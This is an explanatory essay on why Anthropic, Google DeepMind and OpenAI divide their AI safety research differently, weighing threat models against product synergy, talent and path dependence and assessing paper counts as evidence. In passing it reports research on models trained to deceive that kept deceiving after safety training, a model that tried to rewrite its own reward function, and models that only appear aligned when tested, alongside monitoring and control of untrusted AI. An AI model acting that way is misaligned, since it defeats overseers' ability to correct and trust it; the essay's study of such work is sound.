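# Why AI developers' safety research mixes differ: explanations other than threat models

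## What is a safety research mix, and what would explain it?

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. Much of it takes place inside labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Each lab has a limited number of safety researchers and limited computing power for their work, and how it divides these among different kinds of research is its safety research mix. An observer can measure the mix by papers, staff, money or computing power, and the four measures may give different results.

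The mixes differ from lab to lab. Anthropic has published much of the industry's work on interpreting models' internals, while other labs have leaned more towards training models on human judgements of their answers. Each lab may be working on the dangers it fears most, and its mix would then change with its beliefs about danger. But sales or staffing could also shape the mix, and change it even when those beliefs stay the same. Anyone trying to predict what labs will do next therefore needs to know what explains their mixes. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is aimed at governments and philanthropists, who may waste money if they pay for research that labs would do anyway.

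### The labs and their safety work

OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and some of its founders had earlier led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has belonged to Google since 2014 and merged with Google Brain, another Google AI group, in 2023. Safety researchers are a small minority at all three companies. Arb Research's yearly survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), put the safety team below 5 per cent of staff at every large lab it compared.

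Training from human feedback makes a model more likely to produce outputs that people prefer. In the basic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters judge the model's outputs, and training then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to favour the kind they preferred. Later versions replace some raters with AI systems, because people are slow, expensive and unable to judge work beyond their own abilities.

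Interpretability research is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Researchers may look for the internal pattern that corresponds to a concept such as deception, then strengthen or weaken it and see whether the model behaves differently.

Robustness research aims to keep a model well behaved when it receives unusual or hostile inputs, such as a prompt worded to extract instructions for a weapon. In adversarial training, for example, researchers generate inputs that make the model fail and then train the model on them. A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a biological weapon, or dangerous tendencies, such as pursuing goals its users did not intend.

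Some faults are rare or absent in current models, so researchers build them into test models to study them. These deliberately misaligned test models are also called model organisms, by analogy with the laboratory mouse. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained to deceive generally kept deceiving after researchers applied standard safety techniques.

Multi-agent safety deals with harm that arises when AI systems interact, which can happen even if no single system is faulty. An early example involving much simpler software was the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market.

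### The threat-model explanation

A threat model describes how AI could cause serious harm, through whom and how likely that is. A general worry that AI might help terrorists is too vague to count. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's published safety plan, describes how to build a threat model for misuse. Analysts ask what kinds of people might attack, which of the AI model's abilities would help them, what they would do with those abilities and how much damage would follow. Evaluators use the answers to decide which abilities to test for.

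According to the threat-model explanation, labs do different safety work because they have different threat models, and different threats require different technical defenses. A lab that mainly worries about criminals using its model to make a weapon has to keep them away from the dangerous ability, so it trains the model to refuse, watches for suspicious use, vets customers and guards the weights against theft. Most of these measures are of little use against a model that is itself the source of danger. A lab that fears losing control of its models needs ways to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors and to detect a model that behaves well only when it is being tested.

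The two kinds of work may even conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do harm. They think alignment methods that don't increase this risk are possible in principle. But if they are right about current methods, a lab can't address both dangers just by funding alignment. It has to weigh the risk of misalignment against the risk of misuse, and it would use its threat models to do so.

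Google DeepMind's plan, for example, addresses severe harm from artificial general intelligence, defined there as a system that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues sort the risks by the kind of remedy each needs.

| Risk | What drives it | Response in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user with bad intent | Test for dangerous abilities; restrict access, monitor use and secure the weights |
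| Misalignment | An AI system that knowingly acts against its developer's intent | Improve oversight in training; monitor and contain the system in case training fails |
| Mistakes | A complex world, with no bad intent | Out of scope; ordinary safety engineering |
| Structural risks | Incentives and culture, with no single party at fault | Out of scope; new norms and institutions |

For misuse, a lab first runs a safety evaluation to check whether the model has the dangerous ability, and can stop there if it doesn't. Otherwise, the lab adds protections and asks a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to break them. The red team gets extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker might put in far more effort than the red team.

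The work on misalignment is quite different and has two parts. The first is to give better feedback during training, for instance by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. The second is to limit the model's access and monitor it constantly in case training has failed, as computer security does with an untrusted insider. Interpretability supports both parts because it might one day expose a model that only appears aligned, though Shah and colleagues describe the field as too young to do this yet.

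So far the plan fits the threat-model explanation well, but its reasons for leaving things out fit less well. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because they consider severe harm from them much less likely, which is a judgement about threats. But they set aside structural risks and most multi-agent harm partly because such risks are much harder for a developer to address, and a risk that is hard to address can still be large. They also favour methods that fit the current way of building models, because they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030 and want protections that a lab could apply at short notice. Two labs that fear the same threats but expect powerful AI at different times could therefore choose different research.

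The order of events also counts against assuming that a research mix follows from a threat model. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) lists the team's big bets of the previous year and a half: better oversight, evaluations of dangerous abilities together with the policy built on them, and interpretability. The team conceded that these bets "do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk", and said it was now mapping the risks of misalignment to set priorities. Less formal threat models surely guided the bets, but the team made them before this mapping and did not derive them from a worked-out account of the dangers.

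*Core views on AI safety* (2023) bases Anthropic's early strategy on a different question, how hard the safety problem will prove to be. It describes a portfolio of research rather than a bet on one answer. If the problem is easy, existing techniques such as RLHF are nearly enough, and misuse and social disruption become the main concerns. If it is fairly hard, interpretability may be the best hope. If it is close to impossible, the most valuable research is whatever would convince the world to stop developing dangerous AI. A lab can therefore change its research mix because its view of what would work has changed, even if it fears the same catastrophe as before.

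Each of the three labs works on more than one danger. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated in October 2026, treats security, protection against misuse, and alignment as separate areas. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, organises its measures by stage: containment while a model is under research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use it, and protection against both misuse and misalignment on release. If threat models explain the differences between labs, it must be because the labs give different weight to dangers they all recognise.

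### Differences among categories and differences among labs

"Why this mix?" combines two questions. The first is why some categories are larger than others across the industry. Among the papers Delaney and colleagues counted, training from human feedback was the largest category and multi-agent safety had no papers. The second is why labs differ from one another, for example why Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers in that count.

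An explanation can show why labs favor one category of safety research without showing why their mixes differ. Suppose two labs each have 60 safety researchers, who would otherwise divide evenly between training from human feedback and interpretability. Customers like helpful chatbots, and their demand leads each lab to put twice as much weight on the feedback work. Both labs end up with 40 people on feedback and 20 on interpretability. Customer demand explains why one category is twice the size of the other, but the two labs' mixes are still identical. Now suppose that only the first lab sells a chatbot. It moves to 40 and 20 while the second stays at 30 and 30, so the same demand now explains a difference between them. An incentive that acts equally on every lab can't create a difference between their mixes, though it may widen or narrow one that has another cause.

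Incentives that seem to apply to the whole industry often affect companies differently. Several governments have considered requiring AI decisions to be explainable, and such rules would bind every lab. But Delaney and colleagues point out that a company with a lead in understanding its own models might compete better under strict regulation, so the prospect of a rule gives that company an extra reason to invest in this research. Companies also differ in their products. Shah and colleagues noted in 2024 that Google DeepMind's safety policy has to cover many uses of its models across Google, whereas a smaller company might have a single chatbot and one channel for developers.

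The same test applies to threat models. If all labs feared the same things to the same degree, those fears could not explain why their research differs. Their public documents are much alike. AISafety.info's *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) compares the policies under which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. All three cover essentially the same abilities (biological threats, cyberattacks and autonomous AI development) and concentrate more on misuse than on misalignment. This focus on misuse seems at odds with Anthropic's large investment in interpretability. In 2023, the company's leading example of a use for interpretability was detecting models that only pretend to be aligned when tested.

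A defender of the threat-model explanation can reply that these policies list dangers without giving their probabilities, so labs can share a list and still disagree sharply about the odds. Arb Research's comparison of five labs gives this reply some support. The chance of an AI catastrophe that leaders had stated in public ranged from about zero to 25 per cent. Outsiders have no published probabilities for each danger to compare with each lab's research. Working out how far the research reveals those probabilities requires a formal model of beliefs and allocation.

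### The rival explanations

Four other explanations compete with threat models, and each predicts something that fear of a particular danger does not.

Product synergy is the extent to which safety research also makes a lab's products more useful or easier to sell. If it explains the mix, labs will prefer research that improves their products soon, even within a single category. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour RLHF, which improves the next chatbot, over debate, which still needs years of work. In debate, AI systems argue before a human judge. A lab that feared systems too capable for people to supervise would have more reason to work on debate.

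A new lab hires people and builds tools around its founders' research interests. Path dependence means that these early choices keep shaping the lab's work after the original reasons for them are gone. It predicts that a lab's current work will resemble what its founders and first researchers did before the lab existed, so labs with different founders could do different research even if they fear the same dangers. Anthropic's interpretability work fits this prediction, since the company traced it to discoveries that some of its team made about image-recognition models before Anthropic existed.

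Talent could explain why mixes differ, because a lab can do only the research it has people for. Among the tasks it could do, a lab gains most from those in which it has a comparative advantage, meaning that it gives up less other work by doing them than another party would. If this explanation is right, a category should shrink at one lab and grow at another when a leading researcher moves between them, even though neither lab has changed its view of the dangers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on", which Arb Research quotes as a reason not to treat the company as a single agent. Taken literally, his remark would mean that employees' interests determine OpenAI's mix.

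Finally, a lab may choose research that improves its reputation with recruits, customers or regulators. In that case, the categories these groups admire should make up a larger share of the lab's papers than of its staff and computing power. Threat models can justify some selective publishing, since a paper on defences against misuse can help attackers get round them, but they don't justify publishing most in the categories that outsiders most admire.

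These explanations can all be partly true of a single project. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers helped build probes for Gemini, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. The probes address a misuse threat model and protect a commercial product. They also suit the team's skills, and the team turned to such work after its previous main tool had given mostly negative results on practical tasks. The finished probe would look the same whether each of these reasons was enough to start the project or all of them were needed.

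## How different are the mixes, and how well can they be measured?

To weigh these explanations, an outsider first needs to know how much the labs' mixes differ. Most of the evidence comes from counts of papers. The most direct measure of how labs divide their safety research is the count that Delaney and colleagues published in September 2024, but it ends in July 2024 and is out of date. Later counts cover more papers and more recent years, but most of them measure how much safety research a lab publishes rather than what kind.

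### The 2024 count

Delaney and colleagues read existing research agendas and consulted experts to draw up eleven categories of technical research on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm. They then looked for papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by going through the posts on the labs' websites by hand and running a program over arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication. The program picked out papers with a safety-related term in the title and a first author who listed one of the labs as an affiliation.

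Delaney and colleagues included papers dated between January 2022 and July 2024 that were relevant to safe AI development and either came from a lab's website or had a first author at the lab. They judged relevance from the title and abstract, and read further when unsure. They put each paper in the one category that fitted it best, even if it touched on several, and used a language model to check their choices.

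Their first version had 61 papers. They then found that an error in their code had excluded others, and the corrected version has 80.

| Category | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | 21 (34%) | 31 (39%) |
| Interpretability | 17 (28%) | 19 (24%) |
| Robustness | 8 (13%) | 10 (13%) |
| Safety evaluations | 7 (11%) | 9 (11%) |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 (2%) | 1 (1%) |
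| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0 |
| All other categories | 7 (11%) | 10 (13%) |

The correction added ten papers to human feedback but only two to interpretability, so human feedback's lead over interpretability grew from four papers to twelve. Further down the table, the numbers are too small to support a ranking. Robustness is one paper ahead of safety evaluations, and the category of misaligned test models has a single paper. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function. They place it under research on whether AI systems seek power, but they note that it overlaps with work on test models. Moving one such paper into the test model category would double that category's size.

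The most useful figure for comparing labs is Anthropic's share of interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17, but 17 is the total from the first version of their table. The corrected table lists 19, so they apparently didn't update the text to match. If the correction only added papers, Anthropic had between 12 and 14 of the 19, or 63 to 74 per cent.

But that is a share of the category, not of Anthropic's own research. A lab that published 70 per cent of the papers in every category would have the same mix as the whole industry. Anthropic would have had an average mix in the first version only if it had written about 43 of the 61 papers. Whether it leans towards interpretability therefore depends on how much safety research it publishes overall, and on whether the search found the other labs' interpretability papers.

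### Papers that the search missed

Stein-Perlman (2024) shared the corrected count in *IAPS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality. The search also seems to have missed many papers. In the comments on the post, Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated that the count had missed about half of that lab's interpretability output. Conmy named three missing papers and two blog posts that seemed as substantial as some Anthropic updates in the dataset. Conmy added that two more papers would qualify if the interpretability category were as broad as the human feedback category, which included almost any paper about "aligning" a model after its initial training.

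Oscar Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had none of the search terms in their titles and no link from the company's website. The team declined to add them because adding papers for one lab on request would make the comparison inconsistent. For the blog posts, the team had let each company decide what counted as a paper. Anthropic's website listed its "Circuits Updates", a series of short research notes, as a paper, so the team included the series. Part of the measured difference between the labs therefore comes from how they label their web pages.

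By a rough calculation, adding Conmy's three papers lowers Anthropic's share of the category from 63–74 per cent to 55–64 per cent, and adding all seven items lowers it to 46–54 per cent. These figures show how much a handful of papers can change the result, but they are not better estimates than the original ones, because nobody ran a similar check for missing Anthropic or OpenAI papers.

The zero for multi-agent safety has a similar weakness. DeepMind had built Melting Pot, a set of simulated settings for testing whether AI agents cooperate, and had a team for game theory and multi-agent research. None of this work entered the dataset. Some papers had a first author who worked elsewhere, some were not linked from DeepMind's website, and titles such as "Melting Pot 2.0" contain no safety term. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that their figure understates what the labs do. They also noted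 that senior figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area. The zero fairly describes the work that labs presented as safety research under their own first authors, but it is a poor guide to how much they knew or cared about the problem.

Researchers also have to choose what counts as part of a lab. Delaney and colleagues counted DeepMind alone until April 2023 and the merged Google DeepMind after that, which leaves out earlier work by Google Brain and other Google researchers. Counting all of Google as one lab would give a much larger organisation with a different mix.

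### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Arb Research's review covers the year to the end of November 2025 and lists 21 outputs for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 13 for OpenAI and 6 for Meta. The reviewers began with more than 3,000 links from across the field, used language models to help filter them and kept about 800. They warn that a paper's omission is not strong evidence that it is irrelevant. The review also deliberately excludes work on misuse and security, so if a lab moved twenty people from interpretability to blocking attempts at weapons design, its list would probably shrink.

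Still, the lists give a rough idea of how much each lab publishes. Anthropic has 44 per cent of the three labs' outputs in the 2024 count. If it had also published 44 per cent of their safety papers in the earlier period, an average mix would have given it about eight of the 19 interpretability papers. It had at least 12, which supports the common view that Anthropic leans towards interpretability. But including all of Conmy's additions puts its share of the category between 46 and 54 per cent, which removes much of the apparent lean. The two datasets cover different years and follow different rules, so the comparison is inconclusive, but it suggests that Anthropic's specialisation is less extreme than "12 out of 17" implies.

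Lists of teams also show which kinds of safety research a developer staffs, but not how many people work on each. Arb Research found that OpenAI had an alignment team, a Preparedness team and a group called Safety Systems, which included teams for interpretability, robustness, oversight and the safety of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. These teams covered the same main categories as its rivals' teams, including interpretability, where OpenAI published much less than Anthropic. OpenAI had no public research agenda for alignment and no named successor to Superalignment, the team for controlling very capable AI that it disbanded in 2024.

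Research areas have also changed since the 2024 count. The first version of that count included no papers on controlling untrusted AI, methods that keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. For 2025, Arb Research lists 22 outputs on control from across the field. A mix measured in mid-2024 is therefore weak evidence about a lab's current mix.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a much larger sample. They collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies and six American universities, and used a language model to identify 1,178 on safety and reliability. They split the credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI, whereas a first-author rule would credit the whole paper to the first author's institution. By this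 measure, safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'.

The companies' safety work concentrated on aligning and testing models, mostly before release. Universities had come to do most of the research on ethics and bias. Only 4 per cent of company papers dealt with areas that Strauss and colleagues consider risky once products are in use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. All five companies show this pattern to some degree, so it does more to explain why some categories are small across the industry than why labs differ.

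The dataset also has problems that affect comparisons between individual labs. The public database behind it contains no Anthropic papers, so Strauss and colleagues took those from the company's website, and did the same for OpenAI. They counted research blog posts from these two companies but not from the others. The dataset combines Google and DeepMind, which have 969 papers on generative AI after the adjustment for authorship, compared with 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. One incomplete record can also greatly change a lab's citation total. The dataset lacks the full record of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. Adding them would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three quarters.

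A third approach is to measure what share of a lab's publications are about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a January blog study, used 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A language model classified each one as safety work or not from its title, and a statistical model estimated how the share changed over time. The share was rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at Google DeepMind. It was clearly falling at Anthropic, which the study calls its biggest surprise given the company's reputation.

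The fall at Anthropic does not necessarily mean the company did less safety research. As the study notes, the people who build products such as Claude Code may have begun to post more. Anthropic also publishes many of its alignment results on a separate blog, which a scan of its main site misses. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its chatbots, which makes its safety share look small. None of these shares measures how a lab divides its safety work, which could stay the same even if the lab doubled its safety output.

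Even the ranking of labs depends on the measure. Anthropic leads in Arb Research's lists and, according to Strauss and colleagues, in citations for safety and reliability work. The order is reversed at the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), where Google DeepMind staff co-wrote at least 107 safety papers from 2019 to mid-2026, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51. Anthropic often publishes on its own website instead of at conferences, so it ranks lower when conference papers are counted than when web posts are.

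### The field as a baseline

A lab's choices show up as differences from what other researchers were doing at the time. If a lab tripled its interpretability papers over three years and everyone else's also tripled, the lab may only have followed the field rather than decided to prioritize interpretability.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that the share about safety rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Because the conferences also grew, the number of safety papers rose from about 35 a year to about 1,300. OpenAI's rising share of safety posts is what one would expect if it followed this trend. Anthropic's falling share went against the trend, which makes it more interesting if it is real.

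Fashions within safety affect the mix even more. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, robustness against hostile inputs was the largest safety category in the early 2020s, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. From 2019 to mid-2026, interpretability made up about 28 per cent of the safety papers at these conferences, compared with 24 per cent for the three labs in the corrected 2024 count. As a group, then, the labs published no more interpretability than one would expect from the field at large, so any explanation for the category's size must also apply to universities. Anthropic's lead over the other two labs still needs a separate explanation.

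Tests for dangerous abilities made up 2 to 3 per cent of conference safety papers, while safety evaluations made up 11 per cent of the labs' papers. Training from human feedback and related oversight methods made up roughly 27 per cent at the conferences and 39 per cent at the labs. Labs, unlike most academics, have models to train and to test before release.

The smallest counts also need to be compared with the baseline. Multi-agent safety accounted for about 2 per cent of conference safety papers. If each of the labs' 80 papers had a 2 per cent chance of being on that subject, there would be about a one-in-five chance of finding none. The absence of such papers is therefore weak evidence that labs neglect multi-agent safety more than other researchers do. Only five of the more than 2,300 conference safety papers were about deliberately misaligned test models. The labs' single paper on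 the subject is more than one would expect at that rate, but one paper is too few to support a firm conclusion.

These comparisons are approximate because the conference categories do not exactly match those of Delaney and colleagues, and about three quarters of the conference papers date from 2025 or 2026, after the labs' count ended. Results also depend on how each researcher defines safety. Silva gives each paper a single main subject and puts robustness and explanation methods for narrow or already deployed models in a separate class called reliability. Other counts treat some of this work as safety, so two counts of the same papers can report different amounts of robustness and interpretability research.

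Silva mainly criticises the usual boundary, which treats racial discrimination as a matter of ethics and outside safety. Eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. A lab's safety research mix describes only the work inside this boundary, so most of these counts would leave out a lab's bias researchers, even if it had many.

### From papers to staff, money and computing power

Papers stand in for effort, which is what the rival explanations are really about. The relation between the two can be written down simply. Let *s* be the share of a lab's safety effort that goes into a category, and *p* the number of papers that the lab publishes per unit of effort there. For two categories, 1 and 2:

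papers in 1 / papers in 2 = (*s*₁ / *s*₂) × (*p*₁ / *p*₂)

A count of papers depends on both how much effort labs put into an area and how much of that work they publish. The corrected 2024 count has 19 interpretability papers and 10 on robustness, a ratio of 1.9. Labs may have put nearly twice as much effort into interpretability, or they may equally have put the same effort into both and published about half as much of the robustness work.

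The second possibility is realistic, because labs have more reason to keep some kinds of research secret. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability fairly unproblematic to publish, but robustness papers can help attackers, so they suspect that labs do more robustness work than they publish. Labs may also hold back methods that make models both safer and more useful, since competitors could copy them. That would hide some work on human feedback and honesty. Some research also remains unpublished simply because writing a paper takes time.

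Safety work on deployed products is especially hard to see in published research. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, although companies use both widely. An engineer may spend a year improving a filter for dangerous requests without publishing anything about it.

Differences between labs can survive these distortions better than differences between categories. If secrecy halves the publication rate for robustness at every lab, a lab that does more robustness work relative to interpretability than its rivals will still publish a higher ratio of robustness to interpretability papers than they do. A lab that withholds half of everything also keeps the same published mix, with fewer papers. Comparisons become misleading when one lab is unusually secretive about one category, because it will seem to neglect that category even if it employs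 more people there than any other lab.

Publication policies seem to differ between labs. Strauss and colleagues found signs of a general decline in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They cite press reports that the lab may be holding back papers for competitive reasons, and add that it has changed from a pure research lab into the developer of Gemini. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports, from personal contacts, that safety researchers at DeepMind were finding it harder to get resources or permission to publish. Neither source shows whether the restrictions affect some safety categories more than others, which one would need to know to correct the mix for them.

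The amount of work behind a paper also varies. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff, mostly at labs, work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting models step by step according to their outputs and includes most training from human feedback. For 2025, it lists 18 outputs in this area and 44 in sparse coding, an interpretability technique that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The staffing estimate is loose (the reviewers qualify it with "in some sense"), and much of this staff's work goes into improving products. But even if the estimate is several times too high, ranking these two areas by papers would badly misrepresent where people work.

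Labs disclose few official figures that would help measure their research mixes. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute questioned companies about their safety practices and teams, and gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the overall grade combines research with governance and transparency, so two labs with the same grade could have very different mixes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable systems are the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold their training code and the size of their models and datasets.

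Of the ways to measure a lab's research mix, computing power is probably the one that paper counts reflect worst. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers can improve interpretability methods without using the largest models, and that test models are simpler than the most advanced systems. Training from human feedback, by contrast, has to run on the models that a lab sells. A lab could therefore publish mainly interpretability papers while using most of its safety computing power for human feedback. The paper count would not show this, because each paper counts as one however much computing power its experiments used.

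## Do products explain which safety work gets done?

Training from human feedback is the largest category in the 2024 count. It also has the most obvious commercial use of any safety research, because it turns a raw language model into an assistant that people will pay for. Product synergy would explain the category's size. When safety research also improves a product, sales cover part of its cost, so a lab can afford more of it than its concern for safety alone would support.

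A product benefit could double the number of researchers a lab hires for one category of safety work. Suppose a lab cares equally about two categories. In each, the first researcher is worth 12 times the cost of employing them, the second 12/2 times, the third 12/3 times and so on, because researchers solve the easiest problems first. The lab hires until the next person would be worth less than they cost, so it hires 12 people in each category. If work in one category also improves a product, and that benefit is worth as much as the safety benefit, the *n*th researcher there is worth 24/*n* times their cost and the lab hires 24. In general, if *S* is the safety value of the first researcher and *B* the product value, both as multiples of the cost, the lab hires *S* + *B* people. An outsider who counts 24 researchers can't tell whether the lab cares twice as much about that danger or sells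 something that the work improves.

If the lab can't increase its total number of safety researchers, the extra people have to come from the other category, as in the earlier example of labs with 60 researchers each.

The explanation only works if "useful" is defined fairly narrowly. One participant in *Alignment and capabilities*, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if "capabilities" means anything that makes an AI system more desirable to a person or company, then all alignment research is capabilities research by definition. The blog post *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* comes close to this. Its list of areas that serve both capabilities and alignment includes human feedback and factual accuracy, but also interpretability, debate and even experiments on deceptive test models. If every category is useful, usefulness can't explain why some are larger than others.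 The version worth testing is that labs favour safety research that will improve their next products.

### Usefulness and the size of each category

For each of their eleven research categories, Delaney and colleagues judged how much more useful the work would make a company's AI systems. The table shows their judgments beside the corrected paper counts.

| Category | Papers | Likely effect on products |
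|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | 31 | Much more helpful models, and soon; debate and similar methods need years more work |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect but possibly large, since developers can more easily improve systems they understand |
| Robustness | 10 | Opens up higher-stakes uses, sometimes at the cost of peak performance |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Some lessons about making models more capable |
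| Power-seeking | 3 | Possibly harmful, since some methods would limit what AI agents can do |
| Honesty | 3 | Large: fewer false answers and access to new markets |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's way of building AI) | 2 | Little soon; early versions may be less capable |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | None, except that a less risky model can go into more settings |
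| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | Little, because the models are simpler than real products |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Valuable as companies deploy agents that have to cooperate |
| Controlling untrusted AI | 0 | None, except that a lab might be able to deploy a model it doesn't trust |

Research on human feedback, robustness, honesty and multi-agent safety has a clear product benefit and accounts for 44 of the 80 papers. Interpretability and safety evaluations benefit products less directly and account for 28. The other five categories offer products little or no benefit and account for the remaining eight.

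Categories that are less useful to products therefore have few papers, as product synergy predicts, but the more useful categories don't reliably have many. Excluding human feedback, the clearly useful categories have only 13 papers in total, fewer than interpretability alone. Honesty research would be very valuable to a company whose chatbot makes things up, yet it has as few papers as power-seeking research, which might make products worse.

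Labs may withhold honesty research that competitors could copy, which could explain part of this. Commercial value can therefore lead a lab to do more work in a category but publish a smaller share of it.

The categories at the bottom of the table may also be small because they are new. The first paper presented explicitly as research on controlling untrusted AI appeared in December 2023, about seven months before the count ended. A field that young would have few papers whether or not it helped sales.

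Delaney and colleagues considered reputation, regulation and usefulness, but left out the values of a company's leaders and staff because they could not tell which research categories people who wanted to reduce large-scale risks would choose. Their analysis can therefore show that usefulness roughly fits the mix, but not that it fits better than threat models do, because they never worked out what threat models would predict.

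### From a safety technique to a product

Training from human feedback began before any of the three labs had a chatbot to sell. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and three colleagues, from OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere, described a way to train an AI agent on a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. People watched pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score *r* so that the scores predicted people's choices:

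P(a person prefers A to B) = *e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B))

For example, if clip A scores one point more than clip B, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is about 73 per cent. The agent then practised until its behaviour scored highly.

Nothing in this formula is specific to safety. The model becomes more harmless, clearer or friendlier depending on which answers raters prefer. The method can therefore serve a safety team and a product team equally well, often with the same data.

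Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes what happened next in *What just happened?* (2026). Christiano and others saw the technique as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than people. One proposal was iterated amplification, in which a person works with many copies of a trusted AI system, a new system learns to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats. The engineering took a more practical direction, as OpenAI moved from simple agents in toy environments to language models, which Amodei was pushing to make much larger. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values.

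The best-known result came in early 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. This is striking for a company that pays for its models' computation, because a smaller model costs less to run.

In OpenAI's paper, however, the larger model that lost to InstructGPT is plain GPT-3. Ngo describes it as a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers written by people. If that were so, the result would show that reinforcement learning from ratings beats imitation by a wide margin. A fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model does appear in the same chart, but as the baseline for comparing all the others. InstructGPT itself had learned from written examples as well as from ratings.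 Together, the two kinds of training improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did, at least in these raters' judgment, but the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ngo also accepted in the comments that the comparison may favor InstructGPT, which had trained on the preferences of raters like those who judged it, and that allowing for this could shrink the gap considerably.

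ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Ngo traces much of it to WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, led by John Schulman, to let a model browse the internet. A team member later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Schulman gave a safety reason for WebGPT, roughly that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project.

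The other labs took a similar path. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, helped start its first large language model, Gopher, in 2020, and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained from human feedback. The Sparrow paper's title presents it as alignment research. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper, in 2021, presented a general-purpose assistant as a laboratory for alignment, and in 2022 the company trained a "helpful and harmless" assistant from human feedback. As Ngo points out, Anthropic had no such assistant to align, so its researchers had to build one first.

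### How much was human feedback worth?

Product synergy can't explain much unless feedback training was commercially valuable. Christiano (2023) argues in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the technique was "just not that important to the bottom line" at the time, that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments on Christiano's post that feedback training was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT had just reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. Christiano replied that training on well-written dialogues would have had much the same effect, and another commenter mostly credited the free, convenient chat window.

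Comparing two versions of GPT-3 gives a rough test of how much reinforcement learning added, though the versions may have differed in other ways too. OpenAI trained the earlier one to imitate the model outputs that reviewers had rated highest. It trained the later one, released days before ChatGPT, by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. These comparisons are weak evidence about the value of human feedback overall, because the earlier version also relied on people's ratings. Those ratings could have been very valuable to OpenAI even if reinforcement learning added little.

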